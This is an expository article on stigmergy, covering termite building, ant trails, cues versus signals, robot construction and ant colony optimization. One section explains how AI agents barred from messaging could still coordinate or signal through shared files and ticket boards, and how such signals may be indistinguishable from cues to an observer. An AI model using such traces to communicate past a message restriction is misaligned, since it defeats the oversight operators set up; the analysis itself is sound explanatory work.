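# Stigmergy: how agents that cannot message each other coordinate through a shared environment

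## What coordination through traces is

Stigmergy is coordination in which one action leaves a trace that prompts or guides a later action, by the same agent or another. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build, and researchers have since applied it to ant trails, wikis, software projects and markets. In all of these, participants affect one another through something each can perceive and change, and they don't need to exchange messages.

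Suppose two programmers, one in Lisbon and one in Auckland, maintain the same program but never write or speak to each other. They share a ticket board, a web page with a card for every task, arranged in columns such as "to do", "in progress" and "ready for testing". The programmer in Lisbon picks a card about a login page that rejects long passwords and drags it to "in progress". Her colleague in Auckland sees that somebody has taken that card and starts on a different one. She repairs the page, saves the new code and moves the card to "ready for testing". Hours later he sees the card there, tests the page and finds that it still fails on phones, so he attaches the failed test and moves the card back. In the morning she finds the card and the test and continues the repair.

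In each round of coordination through traces, someone makes a lasting change, such as moving a card on a task board or rewriting a file, and someone reads that change, which influences what they do next. The two people don't need to know who the other is or be awake at the same time. They can even be the same person, as when a programmer returns from holiday and learns from the board where she stopped.

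### Grassé's termites

Before Grassé, biologists explained insect societies in two opposed ways (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, 1999). One camp treated the colony as an organism. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in 1911 that an ant colony grows, reproduces and divides its labour much as a body does, with the queens and males as its germ cells and the workers as the rest of its tissue. The comparison did not explain how one worker's behaviour changes another's, and Wheeler conceded that the colony level was "at present inexplicable".

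The other camp denied that there was much to explain. The French biologist Etienne Rabaud held that each insect in a society behaves as if it were alone, and that the collective work is only individual works side by side. He based this partly on paper wasps. A worker that extends a nest responds to the same stimuli with the same reflexes as the female that founded it, whether the cells in front of her are her own or another's. This made Rabaud doubt that the wasps cooperate at all. In hindsight, he had described part of the mechanism of stigmergy, since an insect that treats another's work as its own will continue it.

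Grassé watched termites rebuild a damaged nest and concluded that their coordination depends mainly on the nest and much less on the workers. A particular arrangement of soil triggers a building action, which changes the arrangement, and the new arrangement triggers another action by the same termite or any other. This resolves what Theraulaz and Bonabeau call the coordination paradox, in which each insect seems to work on its own while the colony's work looks organised. The insects interact through what they build, so an observer watching one termite at a time sees no cooperation.

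Scholars translate Grassé's term in two ways. Theraulaz and Bonabeau derive it from the Greek for "sting" and "work", while Parunak (2005), in *Expert Assessment of Human-Human Stigmergy*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, derives it from "sign" and "action". The difference matters because a sting goads an animal into a response, whereas a sign informs a reader who may then do any number of things. The first reading better describes termites, and the second better describes the two programmers.

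For about thirty years the idea stayed within a small circle of insect specialists. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, traces its wider spread to one of them, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, who also belonged to the Brussels group of complex-systems researchers around the chemist Ilya Prigogine. That group studied self-organisation, the appearance of order without a director, and stigmergy was a clear example. Computer scientists then adopted the idea, simulating swarms of simple agents and writing "ant algorithms", which did well on problems such as finding a short round trip through many cities or routing data across a network.

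### Heylighen's definition and its parts

Francis Heylighen defines stigmergy as an indirect mechanism of coordination in which the trace that an action leaves on a medium "stimulates the performance of a subsequent action". Later writers borrow this definition most often. The mechanism has four parts, which are the agent, action, medium and trace.

The definition links actions, and an agent is whatever performs them. Correia, Sebastião and Santana (2017), in *On the Role of Stigmergy in Cognition*, use "agent" for any active individual in a collective, from a cell to a person. Stigmergy can also involve just one agent. In *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II* (2016), Heylighen gives the example of a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages. Each completed stage is the stimulus for the next, so the wasp needs neither a plan nor a memory of what it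 has done. A second wasp that found the half-built funnel could continue in the same way. Heylighen concludes that the number of agents matters less than one would expect, because more agents of the same kind add only speed and scale, while improving the result by dividing the labour requires agents with different skills.

The medium is whatever holds the traces, such as soil, a wiki, a repository or a list of prices. A medium that several agents can reach is a shared medium. Parunak distinguishes the medium from the agents by what others can observe, since any agent with suitable senses can observe the medium's state but not another agent's internal state. The medium may also change by itself. Grass grows back over a disused path, and the scent of an ant trail evaporates unless more ants renew it. Many stigmergic systems combine reinforcement and decay in this way. Correia and colleagues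 allow a medium to change by itself, provided that it alters the traces more slowly than the agents do.

A trace is any lasting change that an action leaves where another agent can detect it. Correia and colleagues compare traces to global variables in a computer program, which every part of the program can read and update. Heylighen stresses in *Stigmergy* that anyone can pick up the information at any time, without learning who made the mark or why. Flocking differs from stigmergy because each bird adjusts its flight to the neighbours it can see at that moment, so the coordination is direct and leaves no trace for birds that arrive later.

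This definition is so wide that calling a system stigmergic explains little by itself. Parunak thinks it would be harder to find a working human institution that is not stigmergic than to find examples that are. Theraulaz and Bonabeau partly concede the point when they describe stigmergy as a class of mechanisms through which animals affect one another, and say that some further mechanism must account for the coherent pattern that results. Local responses can also add up to an outcome that nobody wanted, and Parunak gives herding as an example. To understand a stigmergic system, one needs to know which traces it contains, who can read them and how long they last.

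### Work and markers, amount and kind

Some traces are the work itself. When people cross a field, they wear down the grass, and the bare strip draws the next walkers. The strip is a by-product of walking, though it also guides people. The literature calls such traces "sematectonic"; a plainer term is "work trace". A road sign beside the same path is a "marker trace", which people add next to the work to guide others. In the programmers' case, the repaired code is a work trace and the card's column is a marker trace.

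Markers and the work itself behave differently over time. Parunak recalls that his college used to pave the tracks students had worn through the lawns. Paving made the routes easier to follow but also fixed them in place, because concrete crumbles far more slowly than grass grows back. Other markers can similarly stay in place after they stop matching the facts. For example, a card may sit under "done" for months while the code behind it is broken. Markers are also easier to remove than the work. An administrator can delete every label on a ticket board and the program will still run, but the people who have to change the code must be able to see it.

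Traces also differ in how they affect a reader. In what Theraulaz and Bonabeau call quantitative stigmergy, the stimuli vary in strength, and a stronger stimulus makes the same response more likely. For example, termites mix a pheromone, a scented chemical, into the soil they deposit, and a larger heap gives off more of it and so attracts more soil. In qualitative stigmergy, the stimuli differ in kind and prompt different responses. A mud wasp, for instance, does one thing when it encounters a straight funnel stem and another when it encounters a curved one.

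Parunak points out that the two distinctions are independent, so they give four combinations. The insect examples below are his, and the software examples extend them to the ticket board and the code.

| | Amount matters | Kind matters |
|---|---|---|
| Work trace | Ants drop corpses where corpses already lie thickest; a programmer starts with the file that has the most failing tests | Wasps place the next cell according to the local shape of the nest; a programmer sees that a function is missing and writes it |
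| Marker trace | Ants follow the gradient of a single pheromone; a team takes the ticket with the most votes | Ants respond to a combination of pheromones; a tester takes whatever sits under "ready for testing" |

These categories overlap in real cases. A ticket with both a label and a vote count belongs to two of them, and Heylighen treats the ways stigmergic systems differ as matters of degree.

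### Cues and signals

Traces also differ in why they exist. Biologists separate signals from cues by whom the information serves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) adopts John Maynard Smith and David Harper's definition of a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. A cue also informs others, but it did not evolve to do so. An injured deer's limp, for example, alerts a wolf to an easy kill, which does the deer no good. The OECS entry adds that the definition could be extended to signals that individuals learn or produce deliberately. Applying it to people and software requires that extension.

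Both work traces and markers can be either cues or signals. If a programmer moves a card only to satisfy her manager's weekly report, the card is a marker, but it is a cue to a colleague who happens to read it. If she leaves a function unfinished so that he will see which part she wants him to write, the function is both a work trace and a signal. *Trace Signals* (Tummolini and Castelfranchi, 2007) studies traces used as signals, which let agents interact without a dedicated communication channel, and notes that the range of messages they can carry is limited.

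*Stigmergic Cues and their Uses in Coordination* (Tummolini, Mirolli and Castelfranchi, 2009) describes a simulation of how a cue might turn into a signal. Artificial agents with small evolving neural networks live among safe and poisonous fruits, and their behaviour leaves traces in the environment. The model moves from agents that search individually to agents that adjust to the traces of others, and then to agents that act partly to send a message about which fruits are available. The simulated world is simple and isn't meant to be biologically plausible, but the order of the steps is instructive. Once others respond to the by-products of an agent's behaviour, that agent may gain by shaping them, and communication can begin without anyone having set up a means of communicating.

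The difference between cues and signals matters in practice when somebody forbids messages. An agent can read another agent's half-finished file and plan around it without breaking the rule. But if an agent arranges a file so that another agent will draw a particular conclusion, it has done much of what the rule was meant to stop, even without using a messaging tool. Instructions, training or monitoring might discourage signals, but cues will persist for as long as the agents can see each other's work. An observer who has only the trace may be unable to tell a signal from a cue, because the file can look the same either way. A better test would be whether the agent leaves such traces when it has no reason to expect a reader.

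### AI agents and the ban on messages

An AI agent is a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, that uses tools to act over many steps. It might open a file, run a program, read the error and edit the file, using each result to choose the next step. Companies often run several agents at once on the same project, and those agents need somewhere to put what they produce.

One such place is a store, where software agents save entries under a name and retrieve them later. A common example is a cache, which keeps results so that nobody has to compute them twice. A cross-agent read occurs when one agent retrieves an entry whose current value another agent wrote. It is the smallest unit of contact through a store, and it is useful because logs can record it. Another place is a code repository, a shared collection of program files that preserves the history of every change. A contributor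 offers a change as a pull request, and the person responsible for the code merges it if they accept it. Repositories suit stigmergy well. ACM Ubiquity's *Why Can't Programmers Be More Like Ants?* argues that programmers, like insects, learn what to do next from what others have already done. An AI agent that opens the same repository can see the same information.

A message restriction is a rule or technical barrier that stops agents from sending messages addressed to each other. An operator can write it into the agents' instructions or withhold the messaging tool. The restriction is useful when one agent checks another's work, because the agent being checked cannot persuade the checker to change its judgment. It also helps keep agents that set prices for competing sellers from agreeing on prices, although prices can stay above the competitive level without any agreement or messages, which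 economists call tacit collusion.

The idea behind such restrictions is older than language models. Parunak quotes the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who urged engineers to "ensure that there are few channels of communication between agents" to make unplanned group behaviour less likely. Parunak disagreed. He argued that if agents can barely interact, designers must write every desired group behaviour into the individual agents, which is hard when the surroundings change unexpectedly. He preferred to look for designs whose unplanned behaviour is useful or at least harmless. Both positions assume that the engineer knows how many channels there are. Restricting messages closes the channels built for them, but any medium that one agent changes and another reads can also carry information, even if it was built for something else.

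Suppose the two programmers are AI agents and their operator has removed every means of sending a message. They still have the ticket board and the repository, because they could not do the job without them. Each can therefore see which tasks the other has taken, which tests fail and which files changed overnight. The ban may still prevent a good deal, since it is awkward to bargain, promise or explain by moving cards and editing files. But it may do little to prevent the coordination the operator fears if that only requires each agent to read what the other has done.

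## Building guided by the work already done

Grassé put termites in a shallow dish with a supply of soil and watched what they did. Deneubourg (1977), in *Application de l'ordre par fluctuations à la description de certaines étapes*, summarises the sequence. Workers first dropped small portions of soil here and there, with no relation between deposits. Grassé called this the uncoordinated phase, and it lasted until one deposit happened to reach a critical size. Workers then concentrated on that deposit and raised it into a pillar, or into a thin wall if it had started out long. When two pillars stood close together, the termites joined them with an arch and later filled the remaining gaps to form chambers. A pillar without a neighbour stopped growing at a certain height. Groups with too few termites never built anything.

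No termite in the dish chooses the site of a pillar, because chance produces the first large heap.

### Deneubourg's equations

Deneubourg asked whether the assumptions in Grassé's explanation were sufficient to produce pillars, leaving aside whether the explanation was biologically correct. His main assumption was that soil acquires an odour when termites handle it, and that termites carrying soil walk towards the odour.

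The model follows three quantities, each of which varies over time and from place to place. C is the density of termites carrying soil, P is the amount of deposited soil that still has its odour, and H is the concentration of odour that has left the soil. In one dimension, the first equation is

∂P/∂t = k₁C − k₂P

Termites drop their soil at a rate k₁, and the soil loses its odour at a rate k₂. The odour then follows

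∂H/∂t = k₂P − k₄H + D_H ∂²H/∂x²

It enters the surroundings from the soil, disappears at a rate k₄ by breaking down or escaping, and diffuses from places with more of it to places with less, at a speed set by D_H. The termites themselves follow

∂C/∂t = Φ − k₁C + D ∂²C/∂x² − γ ∂/∂x (C ∂H/∂x)

Here Φ is a steady arrival of newly loaded termites, and the second term removes those that have dropped their load. The third describes random wandering. The last is movement up the odour gradient, which grows with the number of termites present, the steepness of the gradient and γ, the strength of their response. (Deneubourg gives γ the opposite sign.)

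One solution is a floor on which termites, soil and odour are spread evenly. Real termites never spread out perfectly, so what matters is the fate of a small excess of soil. It gives off extra odour, which draws in loaded termites, which drop more soil. Meanwhile other termites wander away and the odour thins out. To find out which effect wins, Deneubourg added a slight ripple to the even state and calculated whether it would grow. It grows if

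γΦ > (√(k₄D) + √(k₁D_H))²

The terms on the right all smooth out the floor. On the left, the strength of the termites' response to odour is multiplied by the supply of builders, so pillars can't form if either is too low. The density of loaded termites on an even floor is Φ/k₁. When it is low, a heap that forms by chance has few termites nearby, so its odour doesn't attract more than wander off, and the heap stays small. This agrees with Grassé's observation that small groups build nothing. In Deneubourg's simulation, Φ was 3 and γ was 0.00463, which is almost exactly the critical value, and the soil formed low, regular peaks around a ring. With half as many arrivals, the termites would have had to respond twice as strongly to the odour to build anything.

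The calculation also gives the distance between pillars. Near the threshold, this distance depends on how far a termite wanders before dropping its load and how far the odour spreads before it disappears. The pillars are therefore evenly spaced, even though no termite measures the gap. Deneubourg conceded that real nests are rarely so regular and suggested adding random variation to the equations.

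For simplicity, he assumed that termites are no more likely to drop soil on a heap than anywhere else, which later experiments put in doubt. In his model, heaps grow only because termites carrying soil gather around them.

### The search for a cement pheromone

The supposed scent in the soil would be a marker trace, and biologists call it a "cement pheromone". Much of the evidence for it comes from Bruinsma's 1979 thesis on *Macrotermes subhyalinus*, a termite whose workers build a chamber around the queen. Perna and Theraulaz (2017), in *When social behaviour is moulded in clay*, report that Bruinsma found evidence of three pheromones. One spreads from the queen, and workers drop their pellets where it reaches a certain concentration, which sets the wall's distance from her. Workers add another to the building material from their mouths. The third marks trails that lead workers to the site.

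Hill and Bullock (2015), in *Modelling the Role of Trail Pheromone in the Collective Construction*, point out that the experiments indicated pillars require both the trail pheromone and the cement pheromone, whereas earlier simulations had produced pillars with the cement pheromone alone. A simulation can evidently build pillars in a way the animals don't, so its success is weak evidence that the animals use the same mechanism.

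Nobody had identified a cement pheromone by 2018, according to *Surface curvature guides early construction activity in mound-building termites* (2018). Researchers who tracked *Macrotermes michaelseni* workers in an arena did find that termites prefer soil their nestmates have recently handled. Caine, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture of the insect society*, take this as support for chemical cues in building. But the termites may simply like the general smell of their colony, which would rub off on anything they carried. Unlike a cement pheromone, that smell would be a cue rather than a signal.

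Other researchers looked for stimuli in the structure and its surroundings. *Excavation and aggregation as organizing factors in de novo construction* reports that, in two *Macrotermes* species, digging sites did more to organize construction than accumulating deposits did. The tracked workers dropped most of their pellets at the edges of these sites. The 2018 curvature study found that early activity was concentrated in hollows and had no consistent relation to slope. *Validating a termite-inspired construction coordination mechanism using an autonomous robot* (Carey, Bardunias and colleagues, 2021) describes testing a rule on a robot. The rule was based on evidence that termites add soil where the humid interior of the mound meets the drier air outside.

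These results were difficult to reconcile because termites in such experiments usually dig and build in nearly the same place. A hollow full of termites might attract diggers, builders or both. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, separated the two activities by supplying loose pellets, so the termites could build without digging. They put 50 workers and 5 soldiers of *Coptotermes gestroi*, a wood-eating species, in a dish with a disc of damp clay five centimetres across. In most trials the disc held two clay pillars or a short clay wall, each six millimetres high. The researchers had heated the pellets to 100 °C for an hour to remove any chemical mark. For at least a day, a camera recorded where pellets disappeared and where they turned up.

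The termites collected pellets from all over the disc but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and along the edge of the disc. They spent relatively little time in either place, so the number of termites there does not explain the deposits, as it would in Deneubourg's model. Something about those spots made a termite more likely to drop its pellet.

The tip of a pillar is both its highest and its most sharply curved point. The wall helped to separate the effects of height and curvature because its top edge is the same height throughout but curves most at the two ends. In 7 of the 11 wall trials, the termites concentrated their deposits at the ends, which is some evidence for curvature. But curvature could not easily explain the deposits at the edge of the disc, because the researchers had smoothed the clay there to meet the dish.

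Water evaporates rapidly from both the edge and the tips. Facchini and colleagues showed mathematically that water evaporates from a damp surface in proportion to how sharply the surface bulges outwards. They then prepared the same dishes without termites and replaced the water with sodium bicarbonate solution, which leaves salt behind as it dries. The salt collected on the pillars, along the top of the wall and around the edge of the disc, closely matching where termites had built.

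If termites respond to evaporation, a pillar can grow without any scent. A pellet dropped on damp ground makes a bump, which loses water faster than the flat ground around it, so the next termite is more likely to drop its pellet there. Deneubourg described the same kind of feedback, but here the stimulus is the shape and dampness of the work itself. The termites' response to moisture may also explain the earlier finding about hollows. Facchini and colleagues think the 2018 study mostly recorded digging, since termites dig towards moisture and hollows stay moist.

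The experiment shows that these termites can begin building on a pillar that no termite has marked, but it doesn't rule out a cement pheromone in other settings. It used small groups of one species and covered only their early choice of building sites, on clay that a reservoir kept constantly wet. On a drier wall, most of the evaporation might come from freshly dropped pellets. A wet pellet that attracts builders until it dries would be very hard to tell from a scented pellet that attracts them until the scent fades.

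### Ants that mark their pellets

The case for a chemical mark is stronger in the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, which builds layers of pillars and roofs above ground. In one experiment, Anaïs Khuong and colleagues compared a pillar that ants had recently built with a similar control pillar made of fresh soil (*Stigmergic construction and topochemical information shape ant nest architecture*, 2016). The ants lingered at the recently built pillar, and the effect wore off after a while, according to Theraulaz's *Stigmergic interactions and 3D nest construction in ant colonies* (2015). The team attributed the lingering to a pheromone in the building material but had not identified the chemical when National Geographic reported the study in *Ants write architectural plans into the walls of their buildings*. Comparing the pillars cannot by itself rule out a general colony smell either.

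The researchers also built a simulation in which 500 virtual ants moved 200,000 particles of soil according to rules measured in real ants. With a pheromone that lasted long enough, the virtual ants produced regularly spaced pillars much like those in real nests. Theraulaz concluded from runs without the pheromone that it was a key ingredient. The virtual ants built many thin pillars and walls when the pheromone evaporated slowly, but a few pillars under a broad roof when it evaporated quickly. Heat and dry air speed up evaporation, so the same ants would build larger shelters in weather that threatens to dry them out, without a separate rule for the weather.

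Although the ants coordinate their building through traces, the height of the roof depends on their body length. They add pellets to the top of a pillar until it is about as tall as an ant is long, and then start adding them to the sides. Neighbouring pillars spread outwards and merge into a roof.

### Whether activity sets off building

The physiologist J. Scott Turner and the engineer Rupert Soar have raised a different objection to the traditional account. They argue that synchronised activity among termites may trigger building more than traces do, so a worker would start building largely because the termites around it are busy and less because of the soil it encounters.

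Some of the evidence fits the idea that active neighbours prompt termites to work. Caine and colleagues report that digging sites with more *Macrotermes* workers attracted still more of them, and Perna and Theraulaz list the density and flow of nestmates as an influence on building separate from stigmergy. Grassé's small groups may have failed because too few termites reached each heap, as in Deneubourg's model, or because there were too few active neighbours to get any termite started. The minimum group size is therefore consistent with both explanations.

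The clay-disc experiment answers part of the objection, because termites dropped their pellets in places where they did not gather. But it tells us much more about where termites build than about when. A burst of activity could start the building, and the surface could then affect where the termites build. Testing this would require varying the activity of a termite's neighbours while keeping the soil, its shape and its moisture the same.

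### Wasps and bees

Wasps building a comb respond more to its shape than to the amount of any stimulus. The paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* builds in a fixed series of steps, and the existing construction prompts each step. Researchers have altered unfinished nests to see whether the wasps would repair them. According to Caine and colleagues, the wasps mostly continued from what they found, even when the alteration made a normal nest impossible. Similar experiments on *Paralastor*, a mud-building wasp, gave the same result.

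Colonies of the stingless bee *Scaptotrigona depilis* build their combs either as one continuous spiral or as a stack of separate layers. In a cross-fostering experiment, researchers moved workers from one type of nest to the other. The workers continued the form they found there, not the one they had grown up with. The difference between the two designs therefore persists because each generation of builders follows the existing comb.

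The shape of the existing structure does not determine everything a builder does. *Polistes fuscatus* wasps repeatedly check some measurements, such as the distance between the nest and the surface it hangs from. Each wasp also tends to build the nest's stalk to the same length every time before starting the comb, and that length varies between wasps. Like the ants' roof height, the stalk length comes from the builder's own rule.

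Because the builders rely on what they find, an outsider can change what they build next without any contact with them. The experimenters did this by placing two clay pillars or altering a comb.

### Robots with a building to finish

A termite colony needs pillars and chambers, but no pillar has to be in a particular place. Engineers usually want a specific building, so they must work backward from that result to local rules that will produce it. In *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014) solved this problem for one kind of structure with TERMES, a team of small climbing robots developed at Harvard that build with foam bricks.

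A TERMES robot senses only its immediate surroundings. Infrared sensors detect the pattern on the bricks beneath it, an accelerometer measures its tilt as it climbs, and sonar detects nearby objects, including other robots. The robot can carry one brick and climb a step one brick high. It has no radio link to the other robots and, according to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, no information about which of them are working. If one breaks down, the rest can continue.

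Each robot picks up a brick, finds the starting point of the structure and follows a one-way route over it, tracking its position and the heights of the stacks it crosses. When it reaches a place where the design calls for another brick, it compares the height there with the heights next to it. It adds the brick only if the structure will remain climbable and the brick won't leave a gap too narrow for a later one. Otherwise it tries further along the route. Then it leaves the structure and fetches another brick. Each added brick thus changes what the next robot may do, and the robots can build in parallel without dividing up the work in advance.

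Before building starts, the user supplies a design, and a program checks whether robots with these abilities could build it. The program then chooses a direction of travel between neighbouring stacks, so that robots can reach every site and leave again without meeting head-on. *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System*, by Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, describes the algorithms behind this step. Every robot receives the resulting map, with the final height of each stack. The researchers proved that robots following the rules will complete the design, though the order in which they place the bricks can vary from run to run.

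A TERMES robot therefore carries far more of the plan than a termite does. It can tell from the bricks in place how far the work has progressed, and from the map what remains to be built. If the user wants a different building, the program has to compute a new map, because the bricks alone would not guide the robots to the new design.

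## Marks that strengthen with use and fade with time

A termite can respond to the shape of the work itself, but a foraging ant often follows a marker trace. Ants of many species lay pheromone on the ground as they walk between food and nest, and ants that come across the trail tend to follow it and add to it. *Electrically Stimulated Fire Ants* (2026) describes how a fire ant worker that finds food too large to carry lays a trail home, and how the workers it recruits reinforce the trail. They reinforce it less as the food runs low, until both the food and the trail are gone.

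### Two branches of equal length

In 1990 Deneubourg, who had earlier modelled the termites' pillars, and his colleagues published an experiment on how a trail forms. They connected a nest of Argentine ants to some food with a bridge that split into two branches of equal length and rejoined on the far side. Neither branch had any pheromone at first, and the ants used both. After a brief fluctuation, most of the traffic moved to one branch. Over repeated trials, each branch became the main route about half the time, according to *Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006).

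So neither branch had a built-in advantage. In each trial, a few more ants happened to take one branch, their extra pheromone attracted others, and the lead grew.

The researchers described this with a choice function. If A ants have already used the first branch and B the second, the next ant takes the first with probability

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

The number of earlier passages represents the amount of pheromone. The constant k represents the attraction of an unmarked branch, so when k is larger, more ants must pass before later ants favor one branch. The exponent n sets how sharply ants respond to a difference between the branches. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999) report in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* that simulations matched the real trials when k was about 20 and n about 2.

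If the first ten ants happen to take the first branch, then (20 + 10)² is 900 and 20² is 400, so the next ant takes the first branch with probability 900/1,300, or 0.69. After 40 passages on the first branch and 10 on the second, the probability is 3,600/4,500, or 0.80.

| Passages on first branch | Passages on second branch | First branch's share so far | Probability that the next ant takes it |
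|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| 40 | 10 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.86 |
| 160 | 40 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90 | 53% | 0.54 |

In the early rows, the probability is lower than the branch's share of past traffic because k still pulls the choice towards one half. The two are equal at 40 against 10. As traffic grows beyond that, the same 80% share produces an increasingly strong preference. With n = 2, a leading branch gains share whenever A multiplied by B is more than k², which is 400 here. If n were 1, a leading branch would never gain share in this way, and most colonies would end up using both branches about equally.

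The last row shows why early ants matter so much. A lead of ten passages at the start raises the next ant's probability to 0.69, but the same lead after 190 crossings raises it only to 0.54.

The function describes the traffic of a whole colony, and several different rules for individual ants might produce the same totals. The 2012 study *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants* called this a weak link between the models and the experiments, since nobody knew exactly how a single ant responds to pheromone as it walks. The shape of a fork also affects which branch ants take. In an experiment by Theraulaz and others, two thirds of Argentine ants took the branch that continued more nearly straight ahead when they had no other cue. *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence* reports that up to 73% of black garden ants, *Lasius niger*, took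 the straighter branch even when both had the same amount of pheromone.

### A shorter branch, and one that came too late

Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and colleagues reported on a bridge with unequal branches in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (1989). According to *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000), one branch was twice as long as the other in one set of 14 trials, and the colony selected the short branch in most of them.

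The first ants to return with food are those that took the short branch both ways, so the short branch has more pheromone when the next ants choose. No ant needs to compare the two lengths. Chance matters less here than on a bridge with equal branches, but a colony can still end up on the long branch if the first few ants happen to mark it.

Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that colonies of another ant species, *Lasius niger*, also select the shorter of two paths, but may do so differently. When the researchers compared models with their data, they found that ants that turned back partway contributed much more to the choice than ants that marked the path in both directions.

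The researchers then ran 18 trials in which they gave the colony only the long branch for 30 minutes before adding the short one. The ants kept using the long branch. Under the choice function, if 100 ants have crossed by the long branch and none by the short one, the next ant takes the short one with probability 400/14,800, or about one in 37. That ant marks the short branch, but meanwhile dozens of others have renewed the marks on the long one.

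This is lock-in, where an option stays in use because it was used before, even though a better one is available. It also happens when ants choose between food sources. In *Argentine ants (Linepithema humile) use adaptable transportation networks to track changes*, Latty, Holmes and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which three trail-laying species chose between a strong and a weak sugar solution. If the ants found the strong solution first, or both at once, they concentrated on it. If they found the weak one first, most of them stayed with it.

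Latty and colleagues also cite work from 2016 in which the ants' memories alone were enough to trap a colony, since ants tend to return to places where they have found food. Removing the pheromone might therefore leave some of the lock-in intact.

### Colonies that did switch

Other experiments show that trail-laying ants can adapt to change, at least in some conditions. Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011), in *Optimisation in a natural system*, gave Argentine ants a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with 32,768 possible routes to the food. The two shortest ran along the outer edges. After an hour, the researchers blocked whichever of the two the ants used more. Within another hour, 73 to 79% of the colonies new to the maze had found the remaining shortest route, compared with 90 to 93% of those that had explored the empty maze beforehand.

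However, ants abandon a blocked route more easily than a poor one. They can no longer reach food along the blocked route, so they stop renewing its trail from end to end. The long branch of the double bridge still leads to food, and every ant that uses it strengthens its trail.

*Effect of the land area elevation on the collective choice in ants*, a 2017 study, tested whether ants would leave a trail that still worked. One branch of a fork climbed and the other descended, and both led to the same sugar solution. Colonies of two species preferred the climbing branch in about 90% of trials. When the researchers added that branch 20 minutes after the descending one, the ants moved to it in 72% of trials. It probably helped that an ant at the fork can feel which way the ground slopes, whereas it cannot tell from there which branch is shorter.

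Latty and colleagues gave 29 groups of about 1,000 Argentine ants three feeders, one with sugar solution twice as strong as the others. Every hour they moved the strong solution to a different feeder but left the routes unchanged. At the end of each hour, significantly more than a third of the foragers were at the strongest feeder, so the ants were following the changes.

They did so with few new trails. The average number of trails fell from 4.2 in the first hour to 1.8 in the third, and in 25 of the 29 groups the final network was part of the original one. Most groups therefore adapted by redistributing ants over existing routes. In the other four, a new trail appeared, each time to the strongest feeder. This fits the bridge experiments, because the late short branch had no marks when it had to compete.

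### What fading and "no entry" marks correct

Evaporation removes the same fraction of every trail, good or bad, so it doesn't directly change which is stronger. It helps because ants must keep renewing a trail for it to survive, and a longer trail is harder to maintain, since each round trip takes more time and the same number of ants must cover more ground. Evaporation also weakens the trail that formed first. If pheromone disappears quickly enough, ants can switch to a short branch that becomes available after they have marked a longer one.

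Bonabeau and colleagues conclude that Argentine ants' pheromone lasts too long for this. Reid and colleagues give its mean lifetime as about 30 minutes, whereas Mashaly, Ahmed and colleagues (2011), in *The Trail Pheromone of the Venomous Samsum Ant, Pachycondyla sennaarensis*, found that a trail of another species remained effective for about an hour. The choice function ignores fading. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella justify this by saying that little pheromone evaporates in an experiment of about an hour. With a mean lifetime of 30 minutes and a steady rate of decay, however, an hour would remove about 86% of a mark that no ant renewed. The fitted values of k and n may therefore partly reflect evaporation.

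Fading does not remove a poor trail that ants keep renewing, and it erases a good trail that they leave unused for a while. A second, longer-lasting mark could help ants find the good trail again. Research reviewed by Latty and colleagues suggests that the big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, has a strong pheromone that soon disappears and a weak one that persists. The strong one directs ants to food that is available now, while the weak one preserves the location of earlier food.

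Argentine ants may have something similar. The colonies that explored the maze in advance built shorter networks, and Reid and colleagues attribute this to an "exploration pheromone" that ants lay before they find food. Familiarity with the maze could also have helped those colonies. But single ants from a separate group, which had no memories of the maze, walked at 10.6 millimetres a second on mazes that another colony had marked, compared with 8.6 on a clean maze, so the marks themselves had some effect.

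Another limitation of attractive trails is that an unmarked branch may be one that no ant has tried or one where many ants have found nothing. At a fork, Pharaoh's ants mark the branch without food with a repellent "no entry" pheromone, which is most concentrated near the fork, according to *The Bayesian superorganism* (2020). The repellent lasts more than twice as long as the ants' short-lived attractive pheromone. In simulations it made foraging more robust and flexible, and it may also prevent an attractive trail from growing out of control.

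A colony may need a separate substance to warn ants away from a path. *Hard limits to cognitive flexibility* describes an experiment in which researchers put a bitter quinine solution at the end of a branch marked with trail pheromone and sugar at the end of an unmarked one. Ants could learn to ignore the marked trails but not to avoid them, so a colony cannot easily turn an attractive mark into a warning.

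Warnings can also become outdated. If food appears on a branch that ants have marked "no entry", the mark keeps away ants that might find it. An attractive trail to an empty feeder is easier to correct, because it leads ants to the feeder, where they can discover that it is empty. To correct an outdated repellent, the colony depends on the mark evaporating or on a few ants ignoring it.

### Ant colony optimization

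In the early 1990s, Marco Dorigo and colleagues turned trail laying into a computer problem-solving method called ant colony optimization. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. With many cities, there are too many possible tours for a computer to check them all. In ant colony optimization, simulated ants build tours, and a number on each road, τ, represents its pheromone.

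The original version, Ant System, repeats a simple round. Each ant starts in a city and chooses among the cities it has not yet visited. Every available road has a weight

w = τᵅ × (1/d)ᵝ

where d is the road's length. The probability of taking a road is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of all the roads available. The parameters α and β set how much pheromone and distance matter. When all the ants have finished, the program updates every road:

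τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + deposits

Here ρ is the share of the old pheromone that evaporates. Each ant deposits Q/L on every road in its tour, where Q is a constant and L is the length of the whole tour. Shorter tours therefore leave more pheromone.

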